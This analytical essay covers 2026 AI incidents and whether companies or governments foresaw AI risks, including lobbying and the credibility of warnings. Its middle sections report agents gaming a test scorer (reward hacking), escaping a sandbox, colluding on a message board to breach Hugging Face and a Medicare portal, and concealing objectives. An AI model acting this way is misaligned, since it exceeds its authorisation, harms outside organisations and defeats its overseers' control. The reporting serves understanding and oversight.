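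Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sets out the votes a bill would need. A bill needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 members of the House to override a veto. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

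## What the 2026 incidents showed about who knew what, and when

A safety plan helps only if somebody notices the danger. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems without being told to, and some of the developers took weeks or months to find out. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet and reported them to the US government.

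### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one the model tries to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyberattacks to see the models' full abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent off the internet and away from other agents.

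Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet through a shared tool for downloading software, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took control of parts of its systems and copied private code and some internal data.

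*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the others.

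OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The difference matters because hiding the answers would stop an agent from copying them but not from trying to trick the scorer.

OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble, which its report dates:

- On 8 May an agent in a training run could not reach the files its task required and tried to get around the block on internet access. Within a week, other agents were leaving requests for files in the shared tool, which became their first message board.
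- On 26 May agents got online through the tool. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test. They worked out that agents were using the tool as a message board and as a route through the network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
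- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the tool, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did both, since some of its staff knew about the message board two weeks before the breach, but the company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance even in early July.

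Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort serious alerts from routine ones, flagged the intrusion within days. On 16 July, the company attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it did not know which model they used. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's network started the investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details that the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have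 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

By then it was 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day. The victim had therefore told law enforcement about the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

Hugging Face also ran into an unanticipated problem when the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its staff's requests to analyse the attack. The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

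### Had anyone foreseen it?

The basic failure, reward hacking, was well known. It occurs when a system scores well without doing the job. Google's X had described it to the White House in 2016, and OpenAI has studied it for about a decade. In a report published in May 2026, METR had analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. About 25 of them involved deception, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible.

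OpenAI had built the sandbox partly to prevent unauthorised internet use, and it already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But it used that software mainly on agents that write code for its staff, rather than on research tests. OpenAI says the version it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is much easier to design an alarm after studying the incident it should detect.

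The agents' cooperation seems to have been the main surprise. OpenAI's safeguards treated the agents as separate, although the company had trained some models to work together. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". It already had a framework for dangerous abilities, but it started to define which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test only after the breach.

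Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the formal scope began on 26 June, but almost all their data came from 7 July or later. They could not check OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May and June. That account is easier to believe because it reflects badly on OpenAI, but it may be incomplete.

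The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they point out. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

METR had called for broader investigations that would trace such behaviour back to a model's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted a law to require it if companies refused.

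### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's review after the July breach uncovered an earlier one. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got past the blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

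Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline of the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The breach happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

The email came 84 days after the breach by the usual count, which uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. Measured in a single time zone, the gap is just under 83 days. By the 84-day count, OpenAI recorded the breach at most 55 days after it happened and at least 29 days before the email.

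OpenAI failed to notice the breach in the first period, but in the second it chose to delay telling the government. That choice is harder to defend, because OpenAI knew about a security flaw in a government server and the government did not. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared its early findings sooner. Marles had met Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

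OpenAI sent the email to a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. A staff member read it about 36 hours after it arrived. The agency told Australia's cyber intelligence service on 15 September, but the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

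Both sides were slow, though OpenAI's delay was at least three times as long as the government's. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI took "way too long" and that Altman had admitted the company's procedures were not good enough. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, accepted that the agency could manage its inbox better.

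On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. The framework puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. There can be good reasons to delay publication, such as giving the victim time to repair a flaw, but they do not justify telling the victim late.

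Australia had no special procedure for this kind of incident. Its ministers set up a taskforce to check whether existing procedures were adequate. They now plan an AI safety law for 2027, at least a year after California began requiring developers to report critical incidents.

### Other breaches in 2026

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. In late September, AP reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. The Indian Express mentions reports of Google models hacking other organisations.

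In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date, and all dates are in 2026.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models in three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public: 30 July |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Australian government: 10 September. Public: 23 September |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Law enforcement and public: by 16 July, from Hugging Face. OpenAI's role: 21 July |
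| OpenAI agents probing US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | Public: by 25 September |
| Google models in other organisations | By late September | By late September | Public: by late September |

No government is known to have detected any of these breaches before a company did, even when the target was a government website. UK AISI did catch agents misbehaving in July, after three days, but in a test it was running itself. Developers hold the records of what their agents do, so they are best placed to notice a breach, but the Medicare case shows that they may not look until another incident prompts them to.

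The AI Act was little help to European officials. It exempts tests before release, so it was unclear whether they could enforce it over the Hugging Face breach, according to The Indian Express.

### How Congress learned about Mythos

In April, before any harm that it knew of, Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos's ability to find software flaws could cause a cybersecurity "reckoning". Representative Lori Trahan told The New York Times that her jaw dropped when she read this. During House votes that day, she crossed the floor to share her alarm with Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, and they drafted their bill on safety testing.

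Few of their colleagues felt the same urgency. Some wanted to put off a technically difficult subject until after the November elections, and others did not want to restrict an industry that President Trump wanted to leave alone. Companies lobbied hard and members argued over details. By the end of September the sponsors had revised the bill several times without getting a vote.

Trahan's surprise is good evidence that a well-placed legislator depended on a company's announcement. It is weaker evidence about the rest of government, since UK AISI tested Mythos that same month and American agencies may have known about it earlier. Better information alone would not have passed the bill, because Trahan and Obernolte soon had a specific warning and a draft law, and the delay came afterwards.

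### Weaknesses in cryptography

In an unusual announcement on 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries" that affect the security of some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not consider this an immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption at once.

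Three days later OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone used AI to look for them. The companies said they had "promptly" told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

The replacement was already available because the government had been preparing for a different danger. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects websites and messages. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public programme to find methods that such a computer could not break. In August 2023, CISA, the NSA and NIST urged organisations to list the cryptography they used and plan its replacement (CISA, 2023), and NIST published the first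 finished standards in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic say the new weaknesses do not affect the 2024 standards, which rely on different mathematics.

The government had a plan for the failure of this cryptography (level 4 on the scale used here) years before the companies found the weaknesses. But it was planning for quantum computers, so this is weak evidence that officials foresaw what AI would do. It better supports the White House committee's 2016 argument that some precautions make sense whatever one believes about superintelligence. New encryption protects against any attacker who can break the old kind, whether they use a quantum computer or a capable AI model.

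Neither the companies nor the government had been in much of a hurry to adopt the remedy. The companies' statement says that they are moving the completion date for their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the federal deadline was 2035 until an executive order earlier in 2026 brought it forward to 2030. The government led in preparing the remedy for this danger, but the companies led in finding a new reason to use it quickly.

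In a separate paper published on 30 November, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of NIST's replacement standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* says that the NSA's warning followed this paper, but the companies say the paper is unrelated to the weaknesses described above. Anthropic said its result posed no practical threat, though it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves. Experts still advised organisations to make their encryption easy to replace, which is sensible if AI keeps finding new mathematics.

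OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they told the government or calculate a delay like the 29 days in the Medicare case. The companies have also withheld their methods. They have a good reason to keep those secret, but it is less clear how the dates would help an attacker.

The government may also have wanted more caution than the companies did. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions. The companies appear to be continuing the research, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument is reasonable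 for weaknesses that others are likely to find soon, but it is weaker if only a few companies have models that can find them, because those companies then have to keep both the models and the results from being stolen.

### Pauses by plan or by surprise

The incidents led to the clearest examples so far of companies giving up time because of a danger, which is level 5 on the scale. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and it held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyberattack tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security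 concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. AP linked the pause to the probing of government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

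OpenAI's July shutdown was a reaction to a breach it had not expected. Nothing in its framework had led it to stop the research model earlier, and staff had let a test continue after finding the message board. Stopping a model that has just attacked another company limits the damage from that incident, though it may also prevent another.

OpenAI's August pause followed more closely from a plan. When the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra, it also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This was roughly the response its framework had set out for that level. The September pause only partly followed a plan. In its August report, OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Stopping the affected training run fit that rule, but the much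 wider pause went beyond it. The incident came less than four weeks after OpenAI had published its plan for preventing another escape.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of anticipation among these decisions, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model. But OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not include staying within authorised limits among the three areas that trigger safeguards, so the company was probably applying what it had learned over the summer. The commercial cost is also hard to estimate, because UK AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December.

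Anthropic's written promises were an even worse guide to its behaviour. In February it dropped its pledge to pause, but that summer it paused some of its work after its own models had broken into other organisations.

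## Why companies might see further, and when their warnings can be trusted

If a company doesn't reliably do what it promises, its warnings about danger may be unreliable too. The people who see the most of a model before its release also stand to gain or lose the most money from what the public thinks of it.

### Belief, access and money

Part of the companies' early lead came from who founded them. Shane Legg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman all worried about AGI before they started companies to build it, and people who thought AGI was centuries away had no reason to start one. The founders chose their work because of their beliefs about AGI, unlike officials, so they would have been ahead of most officials in 2016 even without special knowledge. Their agreement is also weak evidence, since several of them got those beliefs from the same few writers.

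Companies later led in testing because they had access to unreleased models, which governments mostly get only with the developer's consent. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that UK AISI, which had tested earlier Mythos models, did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A British government spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

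Companies also have far more people and money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, and quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025. That is about 730 times the annual budget of the American testing centre, which Kornbluh puts at roughly $10 million. The highest salary on the US government's main pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, whereas Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's share sale made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each.

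Governments had less of this problem with earlier technologies because they had paid for them. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein in a 2025 interview that the Pentagon had funded the early development of nuclear weapons, satellite navigation and the internet, but not of this technology. Officials therefore had to learn about it from private companies.

None of this makes the gap between companies and governments permanent, although Eric Schmidt implied in 2023 that it was. UK AISI narrowed it by hiring from the companies, even though it could not match their pay.

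### Why governments move late

Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on AI and technology policy under the former prime minister Keir Starmer, blames the pace of institutions. He told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that governments think in years, "not weeks or months". He was describing a government that reacts slowly, not one that is unaware of the danger.

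Planning rules can cause a slow government to miss some risks entirely. The British government ranks threats in its National Security Risk Assessment, the basis of its public risk register. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The assessment treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

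The time limit matters more than the likelihood limit. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the minimum likelihood. But even for an official who accepted Legg's forecast of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, that date would have fallen outside a two-year limit until 2026. If preparations take five years, they will start too late under this rule.

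There is a reasonable case for a short horizon, because planners have limited budgets and can estimate the likelihood of next winter's floods much better than that of an AI system escaping control. Ranking a risk highly also doesn't ensure good preparation. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans did not account for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

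One team proposes starting from what a government would have to do. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers. Without agreeing on when this might happen, officials could work out today who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down. In a small trial, the team found that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency but were much less ready for a loss of control over AI. The finding is tentative because the team had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings each.

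Elections further shorten governments' planning horizons, because the costs of regulating AI fall on today's companies and voters, while the benefits may come under another government. Trahan and Obernolte's bill stalled in Congress partly because the November 2026 elections were approaching.

Some governments hesitate to regulate AI because they fear falling behind economically. On 4 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen and other senior European officials met outside Brussels to discuss AI. According to The Indian Express, they left asking whether tougher rules would be worth the economic and diplomatic cost if other countries didn't follow. President Emmanuel Macron of France had already warned that Europe could have the world's best regulations and no companies to regulate. These leaders had heard the warnings about AI, and more information about the models would not have resolved their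 dilemma.

### Did the US government see AGI coming?

Buchanan's interview, which included an early forecast of extraordinarily capable AI, was titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". If the title is accurate, officials knew more than their public silence led outsiders to believe.

LessWrong commenters disputed the title of *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. One argued that a government that believed this would have nationalised or banned work on AGI. Another thought that "the government" was too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated, though particular teams might. A third noted that Buchanan was describing an administration that had left office, and that its successor was deliberately breaking with what it had learned.

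The first objection is too demanding, since people often believe in a danger and do little about it. The Biden administration did act on a belief that advanced AI would matter enormously when it restricted exports of the best AI chips to China from October 2022, which cost American companies sales. But officials justified those controls mainly by the Chinese military's use of AI, so the controls are poor evidence that anyone was preparing for AGI to escape control. When Klein pressed Buchanan on what the administration had done to prepare for AI's effects on the labour market, he got few specifics. Buchanan's account is good evidence of what some senior officials expected, but much weaker evidence that they had a plan.

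Connor Martin, another former official, gives it some support on misuse. He worked on national security reviews of foreign investment at the US Treasury. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he discusses a 2026 Anthropic report on users who tried to get help with research relevant to biological weapons, and recalls that officials had worried about exactly this kind of misuse.

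The third objection points to a lasting disadvantage for governments. When an administration changes, many of the people who understood a problem leave at the same time, whereas Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis have worked on AGI at the same company since 2010.

### What a company gains by warning

Critics say that companies warn about AI because they profit from doing so. Warning that a product might end civilisation implies that it is extremely powerful, which appeals to investors. Warnings can also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the second argument in October 2023, when he accused large technology companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based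 on fear-mongering".

Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal outcome, because a few companies each have a lot to gain from a rule while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy and ten influence over academic research. Nine mentioned managing what information policymakers receive, which is easy for a company that holds most of it.

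Most of those experts feared that capture would leave AI with weak rules, rules aimed at the wrong goals or no rules at all. Ng feared strict rules that protect the largest companies. Companies would lobby differently for each kind of capture, so their lobbying record can help distinguish the two.

### What companies lobbied for

OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules in Europe. In September 2022 it gave European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, as Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023. The EU was considering whether to treat general-purpose models as high-risk regardless of their use. The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not. By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asking the US Senate for a licensing agency.

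Several companies took public positions on California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required safety plans and a means of shutdown for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Few start-ups could have spent that much, so the bill would have been a poor way to protect large companies from small ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks instead. Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported it.

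Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to sue before a catastrophe happened. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, some of them contradicting their employers. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

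*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises critics' charge that Anthropic opposed mandatory safety plans, independent agencies and whistleblower protections while presenting itself as a friend of oversight. Anthropic's current policy framework fits that charge less well. In it, the company argues that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the toughest measures the company proposes. The charge could be true and the framework sincere, since a company can favour regulation and still try to weaken the parts that would burden it most.

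The industry's political donations show the same split. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules over stricter state ones. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

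Brockman's donations seem to conflict with the simplest form of the charge, which is that OpenAI warned about superintelligence to bring in strict rules that would shut out rivals. In 2023 he co-wrote OpenAI's post on superintelligence, which called for an international inspection agency, but he later paid to defeat the people writing strict rules. He may have been holding out for a national law. On the whole, the lobbying supports the worry about weak rules better than it supports Ng's. OpenAI seems to have gained authority from its warnings and then used some of it to argue for gentler laws.

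### Warnings from people who left

The marketing explanation works best for executives and poorly for people who damage their own prospects by speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this would cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such equity away.

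William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. According to an opinion article in Time, he said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A company trying to look important would not choose to advertise this. Senator Josh Hawley said at the hearing that former insiders had less interest than executives in giving an optimistic account. The article says that most policymakers in Washington had dismissed AGI as hype or a metaphor, so insiders were useful to the Senate partly because they confirmed that the companies were serious about it.

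Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, then put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

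Insiders who leave are more credible about their motives than about the size of the danger. Many joined these companies because they already feared AI, much as the founders did. People who find the danger exaggerated don't resign in protest, so the public hears from only one side. A large company is also likely to have some protest resignations even if there is no danger. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving with a public warning in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be more than 99 percent. One resignation is therefore weak evidence by itself. A sharp rise in the number, or specific facts like those Saunders gave, would be much stronger evidence.

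### How much a warning should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, shows why the cost of a warning matters. Let *p* be a person's belief that a risk is real before hearing the warning, *a* the chance of the warning if the risk is real, and *b* the chance of the same warning if it is not. Then:

**Belief afterwards = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)**

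Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a risk is real. A warning that costs the company little, such as a blog post, might appear 80 percent of the time if the risk is real and 60 percent of the time if it isn't, because it brings the company attention either way. Seeing that warning should raise the person's estimate to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.42), or about 36 percent. A warning that costs the company a lot, such as withdrawing a profitable product, is rarer in both cases but much rarer if the risk isn't real, so it should raise the estimate more.

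| Warning | Chance if the risk is real | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Costly | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| Costly, from someone already convinced | 40% | 25% | 41% |

The last row shows a limit of the method. Someone who gives up a fortune for a belief proves they are sincere, but the belief may still be mistaken. AGI companies select their founders and many of their staff for this conviction, so even their sacrifices should persuade an outsider less than the second row suggests.

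A listener can also learn something from a company's silence, but not much when speaking would hurt the company. In this example, if no such warning comes, the listener's belief that the risk is real falls only from 30 to 21 percent, because the company would have kept quiet 60 percent of the time even if the risk were real.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Four independent warnings that were easy to make would raise a belief from 30 percent to about 58 percent. If three of the companies were just following the first, the belief should rise only to 36 percent.

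### Amodei's call to slow down

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued for slowing how fast the best models improve, through outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours. Such quick agreement looks more like a response to Amodei than three independent conclusions, so the four statements together deserve little more weight than one.

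Most of the essay required little of Anthropic itself, because it asked everyone to slow down together. Its only unilateral commitment was to the evaluators. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. It also reports Anthropic's disclosure that, in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. A company's budget also indicates how seriously it takes the risks, and 6 percent suggests modest concern.

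Martin's more sympathetic explanation is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that they all slow down, but each does best by racing, whatever the others do, so they all race. A sincere company in this position would write much the same essay as an insincere one and still release its next model on time. The release is therefore weak evidence that Amodei was bluffing, and the essay is weak evidence of the danger.

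The market's reaction counts against the idea that he was promoting the share sale. AI stocks fell in the days after the essay, according to Martin, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. In the same days, Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. The delay could be a real sacrifice, but a company might also prefer to wait when prices are falling. Both companies also paused training that year, which is better evidence of sincerity.

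### Wang's warning

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of systems that improve themselves. Common Dreams reports that he was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Wang urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions."

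Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down, asked governments to intervene or described the different actions. By the test above, the warning carries little weight because it committed Meta to nothing. It still deserves a little more weight than the same words from Anthropic, because Meta has no reputation for caution to protect and so was less likely to give such a warning. Its chief executive called doomsday talk irresponsible in 2017, and the company refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

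### Risk factors in a share offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft of its share-offering document, so all its warnings later that year came with a share sale in prospect. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

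Under American law, investors can sue a company whose filing omits or misstates an important risk, but they have little ground to sue one that lists too many, so lawyers include nearly everything. The State of AI, a website about the industry, pointed out before the filing that Anthropic could hardly play down the risk of extinction when the head of its alignment science team was warning about it under his own name. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. The general warning was therefore almost certain to appear whether or not the risk is real, so it should barely change anyone's mind.

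The length of the risk factors section is no better as evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section and 15,600 in Meta's. But the second-longest, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology that is not expected to cause human extinction.

Anthropic's specific admissions are more useful, particularly the embarrassing ones:

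- Models may recognise when the company is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to judge their safety.
- Because models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that research and corrupt the training of later models.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.
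- It may release models whose behaviour it "cannot adequately verify", in words that Kornbluh quotes.
- Insurers may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe, even if they all pooled their resources.

A company that wanted only to seem powerful would have no reason to tell investors that it may be unable to check its own products. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School, who says Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

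Some of Anthropic's IPO filing is promotional. The company presents itself as well placed to deal with the dangers it lists, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* observes, and tells investors that the market will reward trustworthy AI. It also warns that competitors may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and that an accident at any frontier developer could bring a backlash against all of them, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Anthropic therefore has a selfish reason, though not necessarily a bad one, to want its competitors regulated.

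thezvi, who read the whole document closely, came away with the opposite complaint. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and tried to sound like a normal company. He also read it as saying that the business would lose to its rivals unless its AI learned to improve itself. If talk of extinction were good for the share price, Anthropic would have dwelt on it here. Its restraint suggests that the company's lawyers and bankers, at least, regarded the danger as a cost.

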